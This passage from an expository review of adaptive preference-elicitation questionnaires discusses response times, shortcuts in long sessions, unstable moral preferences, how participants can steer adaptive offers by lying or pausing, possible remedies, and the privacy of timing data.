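Query theory, a psychological account of why order has such effects, holds that people build a preference by asking themselves for reasons, first for one option and then for the other. The reasons that come up first make later ones harder to think of. Help text about how reliably the $40 will arrive brings up a reason for waiting first, and the person may then think of fewer reasons for taking the $25. On this account, even an accurate explanation can make someone more patient.

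### When more questions make predictions worse

Li and colleagues studied a slower change, the shortcuts that people develop as they get used to a task.

In the first of four studies, 300 people made 16 choices between earlier and later payments, then repeated them with slightly different amounts. Each amount and delay was hidden in a box that opened when the cursor moved over it. On average, people opened boxes 8.9 times on the first question and 4.9 times on the last. They also increasingly compared amounts with amounts and delays with delays, instead of considering each offer as a whole.

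The shortcuts depended on the units used for the delays. Some people saw delays in days, and others saw the same delays in hours (48 hours instead of two days). Those who saw hours increasingly focused on the delays, and their fitted odds of choosing the later payment were about half those of people who saw days. People who came to compare amounts more often also became more patient (a correlation of 0.31). They were no less consistent in later questions, which suggests they had settled on a method and weren't answering carelessly.

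The other three studies examined when more answers stop helping to predict something else. Two of them used DEEP, the adaptive procedure tested earlier against price lists.

| Study | People | What the researchers predicted | When predictions stopped improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEEP, 20 questions | 1,308 | 12 other choices about delayed payments | Peak after 9 questions for the discount factor, 7 for present bias |
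| Same session | 1,308 | Self-reported behaviour, such as smoking and flossing | Plateau from 6 questions for the discount factor |
| DEEP, 20 questions | 417 with credit scores | Credit score | Plateau from 7 questions for the discount factor |
| 20 fixed choices between laptops | 70 | A choice from six other laptops | Peak after 6 questions, or after 3 if the predicted choice came first |

For real-world behaviour, which matters most, the evidence supports a plateau, where further questions didn't improve predictions, rather than a peak, after which they made predictions worse. Li and colleagues also caution that DEEP's questions get harder as it approaches the point where a respondent is indifferent between the options, so noisier answers may explain part of the decline.

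The laptop study avoids that problem because everyone saw the same questions in the same order. An eye tracker showed that people looked at 77% of the information on the first question and 61% on the last. When the choice to be predicted came at the end, the model used the first six answers to give the laptop people chose an average probability of 69%. Adding later answers lowered that probability, even though they were closer in time to the final choice. This is hard to explain if people were simply getting clearer about what they wanted.

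These shortcuts also affect response times. Someone who looks at half as much information will probably answer sooner, and a program could wrongly treat the speed as a sign of a strong preference. By the end of a long session, the program might assign the highest confidence to the answers that are least useful outside the task.

Li and colleagues suggest changing the format, adding filler questions or taking breaks to keep people from settling into a shortcut. A cue-adaptive program could do this when someone's answers become suspiciously fast. But Li and colleagues' comparison of days and hours shows that changing the format can change the choices. Asking fewer questions is safer than replacing one distortion with another of unknown size.

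### Does help reveal a preference or create one?

Suppose someone hesitates over the $40, reads an explanation, and decides to wait. On one view, the explanation revealed a preference they already had. They knew what they wanted but hadn't understood the offer or thought about what it involved.

Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, argue for this view using a more complicated preference. They asked 400 people to describe the social media feed they would like. A language model then interviewed some of them about details they might have missed, such as how much sarcasm they wanted in a humorous feed. The rest revised their descriptions themselves, following similar instructions. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed built from the interview and 29% preferred the one built from their first description. The other group was almost evenly split. So the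 questions themselves seem to have helped people get a feed they liked better.

On the other view, the person had no settled preference to reveal and built one out of whatever the program brought to mind. Popowski and colleagues also allow for this, describing people's first ideas about a feed as vague and unstable and noting that people may move away from their earlier intentions during the process. Liking the result doesn't show which view is right, because someone who came to want less sarcasm only because of the interview would also be pleased to see less of it.

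A researcher could test the two views by writing two explanations of the $40 offer, both accurate and equally clear, and assigning them at random. One might begin with the date the $40 arrives, and the other with the immediate availability of the $25. If the program is only clearing up a misunderstanding, both groups should be equally willing to wait. If 75% of one group waits and 60% of the other, the wording has shaped the preference. Asking again a week later, without any explanation, would show whether the effect lasts.

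The same design works for coarse questions. Participants who answer the $40 question slowly would next see an offer, $80 for half of them and $26 for the other half, and then all of them would answer the $40 question again. Nearly everyone finds both offers easy to decide on, so the responses reveal little about k. Any difference between the two groups' final answers would have to come from the offer they saw in between.

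How much this matters depends on what the answers are for. If the program is helping someone choose a savings plan, helping them form a preference may be part of the service, as long as they still agree with it later. If a bank wants to predict who will repay a loan, an estimate made with the help of an explanation may reflect how someone thinks just after reading it, rather than how they think at home with a credit card bill. For prediction, this is another reason to explain the offers to everyone at the start and then keep the wording the same.

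### Unstable moral preferences

Unsettled preferences are a particularly serious problem for moral questions, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boestler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) question the common assumption that people answer such questions consistently. They had participants compare 60 pairs of patients a day for ten days, and report that many gave noticeably different weight to the patients' features from one day to the next. On some pairs that came up every day, 10% to 18% of answers differed from the person's most common choice, and answers seemed to vary more when people found the decision difficult.

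Keswani and colleagues then simulated people with such preferences to see whether adaptive questions would still beat random ones. In each condition, 50 simulated people answered up to 50 comparisons. One adaptive method selected the pair closest to a tie under its current estimate, and another, a Bayesian method, selected pairs by information gain.

| Simulated preferences | Adaptive questions compared with random ones |
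|---|---|
| Narrowed to the most important of 5 features after 10 questions | Bayesian method ahead within about 10 more questions |
| Narrowed to the most important of 10 features after 20 or 30 questions | Similar or worse for the rest of the session |
| Switched to unrelated weights on 10 features | Similar or worse after the switch |
| Followed if-then rules on a few features, while the program assumed a weighted sum | Similar or worse |
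| Stayed fixed, but with random errors that mattered most near ties | Bayesian method still better |
| Weights varied at random from question to question | About the same at almost every level of variation |

Adaptive questions did worst when preferences involved many features and changed late. By then the program had adapted to the old preferences and still used them to choose its next questions. Random questions avoid this problem because they don't depend on earlier answers. Ordinary noise in answers about nearly tied options did little harm to the Bayesian method, which accounts for it.

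These simulations didn't include response times, so it's unclear whether hesitation would help. The program might be able to use it to detect that someone is reconsidering. But people could be slow and inconsistent either because their weights keep changing or because their weights are fixed and the options are nearly tied, and finer questions would suit only the second case.

Keswani and colleagues suggest ignoring early answers or giving them less weight if the researcher expects preferences to be unstable at the start. This conflicts with the factorisation, which requires the analysis to keep every answer that influenced the choice of questions. One solution is a model that allows preferences to change during the session, so that early answers stay in the analysis but count for less.

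A simpler solution is to ask a few preset questions first, then adapt the later ones without using the answers to the preset ones. The researcher can then safely discard those answers. The preset questions also let people get used to the task, and response times on these questions can help establish each person's pace, provided the researcher keeps those times in the analysis.

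## People who manage their timing, and what timing gives away

The distortions described so far arise even when people answer honestly and at their natural pace. Someone who knows that their answers affect later questions may have a reason to answer dishonestly and to speed up or slow down, especially if the researcher pays out one of their choices.

A procedure is incentive compatible if answering truthfully is in the person's own interest. Economists often try to achieve this by drawing one question at random at the end and giving the person whatever they chose in it. Healy (2026), in *ExpEcon Methods*, shows that this works for a fixed list of questions if people like a gamble more when one of its prizes improves and none gets worse, which is a mild condition. A false answer to the $40 question leaves the person with the option they like less if that question is drawn, and makes no difference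 otherwise.

### Steering the questions

The argument fails when a false answer can improve later offers. Suppose a program asks two questions and pays out the person's choice on one of them, picked at random. It first offers $25 today or $40 in 30 days. In the second question, it changes the delayed amount to $30 for people who chose to wait and $50 for people who chose the $25.

A person with k = 0.01 values the $40 at $30.77 today. If they answer truthfully, they choose the $40, then see the $30 offer and take the $25 instead. Their payment is worth (30.77 + 25)/2, or $27.88, on average. If they pretend to prefer the $25 at first, they see the $50 offer, which is worth $38.46 to them, and their average rises to $31.73. Everyone with k below 0.02 gains from the same lie. If they all told it, the program would classify no one as patient.

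A cue-adaptive rule lets people steer their offers through their timing as well as their answers. The earlier rule follows a slow acceptance of the $40 offer with $42 instead of $30, so a person can get a better offer by pausing before answering truthfully.

| What a person with k = 0.01 does at $40 | Next offer | Average value of the payment | Where the program puts k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts promptly | $30 | $27.88 | Between 0.007 and 0.02 |
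| Takes the $25, which is a lie | $50 | $31.73 | Between 0.02 and 0.033 |
| Accepts after a deliberate pause | $42 | $31.54 | Just below 0.02 |

Pausing gains almost as much as lying, with less risk. If the draw picks the first question, the liar gets $25 instead of the $40 they wanted, while the person who paused has lost only a second. A lie may also contradict a later answer, but someone who only pauses still answers truthfully, so a consistency check won't catch them.

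Impatient people may have the opposite incentive. If a quick refusal of the $40 leads to $50 and a slow one to $42, someone with k = 0.025 does better by refusing quickly. Patient people would then seem closer to indifference than they are, and impatient people further from indifference than they are, so both groups would seem less patient than they are.

### Remedies, and whether they cover timing

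In the appendix to their paper on loss attitudes, Chapman and colleagues discuss how to protect DOSE against false answers. One remedy is to draw the payment question, after the session, from all the questions the program could have asked. If the person has already answered it, that answer counts, and if not, they answer it then. This also protects against strategic pauses, because neither a lie nor a pause can change the offers in the draw. The drawback is that people have less reason to take each question seriously. If the program asks eight of 200 possible questions, there is only a 4% chance that any of those eight answers will count.

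Another remedy is to let the program choose for the person. It estimates their preferences, draws a question they haven't answered, and gives them the option it predicts they would prefer. If the model of preferences is right, answering truthfully is then best for the person. If the estimate uses response times, people have a good reason not to fake a pause, because it may lead the program to choose badly for them. But an honest person who pauses because the phone rings could lose money in the same way.

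Healy similarly recommends paying people as if they had answered an equivalent fixed list. Suppose the list offers $30, $40 and $50, and the program works out the missing answers from the ones it has. A truthful person with k = 0.01 gets an average value of $31.41. If they falsely refuse the $40, the program fills in a refusal for the $30 too, and their average falls to $29.49. Pausing doesn't affect what they get, as long as the program fills in the list from choices alone.

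Chapman and colleagues also suggest treating manipulation as a rival hypothesis, with a prior probability, and selecting questions that test it. For example, the program might start with a 10% chance that someone who took the $25 was steering. It could then offer $38 and announce that this is the last question, so that steering could no longer gain anything. With the noise assumed in the earlier calculations, a steerer with k = 0.01 would accept about 84% of the time, and an honest person with k = 0.025 about 21% of the time. An acceptance would raise the chance of steering to about 31%.

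Staged pauses are harder to detect, because people who fake them give slow, consistent answers, as do people who are merely cautious. A program designed to detect fake hesitation would therefore tend to flag the most careful participants.

Echenique and Prasad (2019), in *Incentive Compatible Active Learning*, consider correcting for manipulation afterwards. In their example, a researcher raises a sure payment until the person prefers it to a coin flip for $1, then pays out the person's choice on one of the questions asked. Someone who values the coin flip at 50 cents should hold out for more, since the earlier questions still pay the coin flip and the last one may pay a larger sure amount. How long they hold out depends predictably on their attitude to risk, so the researcher can infer the true value. But this correction would misjudge anyone who answered honestly.

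Echenique and Prasad also show that a payment based only on the final decision can make truthful answers optimal while the program halves the remaining range with each question. Seven questions would narrow the range to less than 1% of its original width. But their analysis covers false answers, so a designer who let pauses influence the final question would need a new proof.

### Do people manipulate adaptive questionnaires?

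There is little sign that people manipulate adaptive questions. Ray, Golovin and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Rapid Optimal Adaptive Design (BROAD)*, report that people found it difficult to manipulate questions about risk by misreporting their preferences, and that the data showed no evidence of attempts. Chapman and colleagues describe a 2012 version of that work, in which a risk-neutral person who could foresee all ten questions would earn only 8% more than one who took the better option each time. Telling participants that they could manipulate the sequence did not raise their average earnings, and most said they hadn't tried.

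Chapman and colleagues consider manipulation even less likely in their own survey, because it was short, its participants had little experience of such experiments, and nobody explained to them that the questions adapted. As a precaution, they still capped the largest prize at $7 in every second question about risk.

This evidence is reassuring about lies, but a useful lie requires planning several questions ahead. People can much more easily discover that hesitating brings better offers, particularly if they answer many surveys. The best evidence on whether people manage their timing comes from bargaining.

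### Buyers who hurry

In *Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2023), a seller offers a voucher to a buyer, and only the buyer knows its value to them (between 0 and 100 points). If the buyer refuses, the seller makes one more offer, but any gains from the second deal shrink by a fifth. A slow refusal suggests that the first price was tempting, so the seller has less need to lower it. Buyers should therefore want to refuse quickly.

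In one experiment, 90 people played some rounds with buyers' decision times hidden and others with them visible, in one of two orders. Each decision period lasted 11 seconds, no matter how quickly the buyer decided. In the visible rounds, the seller saw a message as soon as the buyer clicked, and a single sentence in the instructions explained this to both sides.

Buyers refused good offers more slowly than bad ones in every condition. In the first half of the session, neither side seemed to notice that timing mattered. In the second half, sellers who could see the times asked for more after slow refusals, and buyers who knew that sellers could see their times decided faster than buyers whose times were hidden (p = 0.01). So people disguised their timing when it helped them, but only after the change of rules had drawn attention to it.

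Buyers only partly disguised their response times, which still reflected how good the offer was. In the second half, buyers earned an average of 18.4 points when their times were visible and 21.1 when they were hidden, a difference that was only marginally significant (p = 0.1). Sellers whose first offer had failed earned 13.7 points when times were visible and 10.7 when they were hidden. Visible times may not fully explain these differences, because sellers in the visible rounds also started with higher prices.

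Another 66 people, acting as sellers, saw the times in writing. Of these, 57 tended to ask for more after slower refusals, and their average earnings were 14.1 points, compared with 11.6 for sellers who had bargained without seeing times. When then asked which of two recorded refusals had led to the better deal for the buyer, they favoured the faster ones. This shows that they understood the advantage of speed, but it doesn't show whether they could have faked it.

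Faking speed is difficult because it reduces accuracy. In the drift-diffusion model, if a person with a drift of 1 lowers their caution from a = 1 to a = 0.5, their mean decision time falls from 0.76 to 0.23 seconds, but they pick the worse option 27% of the time instead of 12%. Konovalov and Krajbich point out that delay has no such inherent drawback. A questionnaire that gives better offers to people who hesitate would therefore be easier to exploit than the bargaining game, where buyers had to hurry.

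Timing also reveals information outside the laboratory. *Deliberation during online bargaining reveals strategic information* reports that eBay buyers and sellers take hours longer to accept bad offers and to reject good ones. In an online survey by Konovalov and Krajbich, 44% of the 179 respondents who bargain said they pay attention to how long the other side takes to respond.

### What observers learn from someone else's pause

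People also read each other's timing when they aren't bargaining. Frydman and Krajbich (2022), in *Using Response Times to Infer Others' Private Information*, had 72 students guess in turn which of two equally likely states was the true one. Each student saw the earlier guesses and received a private hint that was right two times in three. When a student went along with the majority, the others couldn't tell from the guess alone whether that student's hint had agreed with it.

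The time a student took to guess could often reveal whether their hint agreed with the majority. Students who followed the majority took an average of 1.91 seconds when their hint agreed with it and 3.87 seconds when it didn't. When students could see these times, those whose own hint conflicted with the earlier guesses were more likely to trust it if the previous student had been slow.

Students' response times were about the same whether or not others could see them (p = 0.39 for a difference). But students earned $1 for a correct guess regardless of what anyone else did, so they had no reason to disguise their timing. The result suggests that being observed need not change people's timing much when they gain nothing by disguising it.

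Preferences are harder to infer from response times alone than when choices are visible. In *It's not all about choices*, 46 observers watched other people divide money, with the choices and response times each either shown or hidden. When observers could see the choices, their learning about how generous the others were was close to the best possible. When they saw only the times, they still learned something, but fell well short of that. PsyPost's *Decision speed a new window into hidden social preferences*, a news article on what appears to be the same research, reports that observers did slightly better than chance even when they saw neither, so some of their success with times alone may have come from general assumptions about how people behave.

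### What a response time discloses

A computer can measure time without these difficulties and compare each answer with thousands of others. In their earlier paper on inferring preferences from response times, Konovalov and Krajbich give the example of a voting booth. In a community where most people strongly favour one candidate, a long stop in the booth may signal dissent, even though the ballot is secret.

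The same can happen in a questionnaire. Suppose a firm asks its staff whether they support a new policy and everyone says yes, but 5% of them were torn. At the odds of 38 to 1 calculated earlier for an answer that takes over two seconds, a slow "yes" raises the chance that the person was torn from 5% to about 67%. The delay discloses something about how strong their support is, which they did not choose to report.

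A wrong inference can also harm people. If one answer in ten is slow because of an interruption, only about 10% of slow "yes" answers come from people who were torn. A manager who doubted everyone who gave a slow "yes" would be wrong about nine in ten of them, and those people might never learn why the manager doubted them.

Deleting the answers before sharing the data doesn't solve the problem, because response times alone can give a fair estimate of someone's patience. Deleting the times may not solve it either, because anyone who knows the program's rule can tell from the $42 question who hesitated.

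Privacy therefore seems to conflict with the need to keep everything that influenced the choice of questions. A designer can reduce the conflict by having the program immediately label each response time "fast", "normal" or "slow", use only the label, and discard the exact time. The record still contains everything the program used, but the estimates lose some precision. The labels are still sensitive, so the researcher should protect them as carefully as the answers.

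### Telling people that timing counts

The main argument for disclosure is that people can't decide what to reveal if they don't know what the program measures. Disclosure is also fairer, since otherwise only those who work out the rule can take advantage of it. Echenique and Prasad note that experimental economists believe participants should know as much as possible about the design and that researchers should not deceive them. Chapman and colleagues partly rely on people not knowing that the questions adapt, which fits poorly with that norm.

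The objection to disclosure is that it changes the timing. Some people will stage pauses, and others may rush because they feel watched. People who expect help when they hesitate may wait for it, as some participants did in the study by Liu and colleagues. The times would then be weaker evidence of preferences, and the program's model, fitted to people who hadn't been told, might no longer apply.

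The experiments suggest this depends on what people stand to gain, since the buyers hurried but the students showed no detectable change. A researcher who draws the payment question from a fixed list could truthfully tell participants, "We record how long you take, and this may affect which questions you see, but not what you can earn." To measure any remaining effect, the researcher could tell everyone that they are being timed, give only a random half the further explanation, and compare the two groups' times and choices on the same preset questions.

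A lender that uses the estimates to set interest rates could not truthfully make that promise. Its customers have the most to lose if their hesitation is measured without their knowledge, so they have the strongest claim to be told. Once told, they also have the strongest reason to change their timing. If response times stop predicting anything after the lender honestly explains their use, it should go back to using the choices alone.
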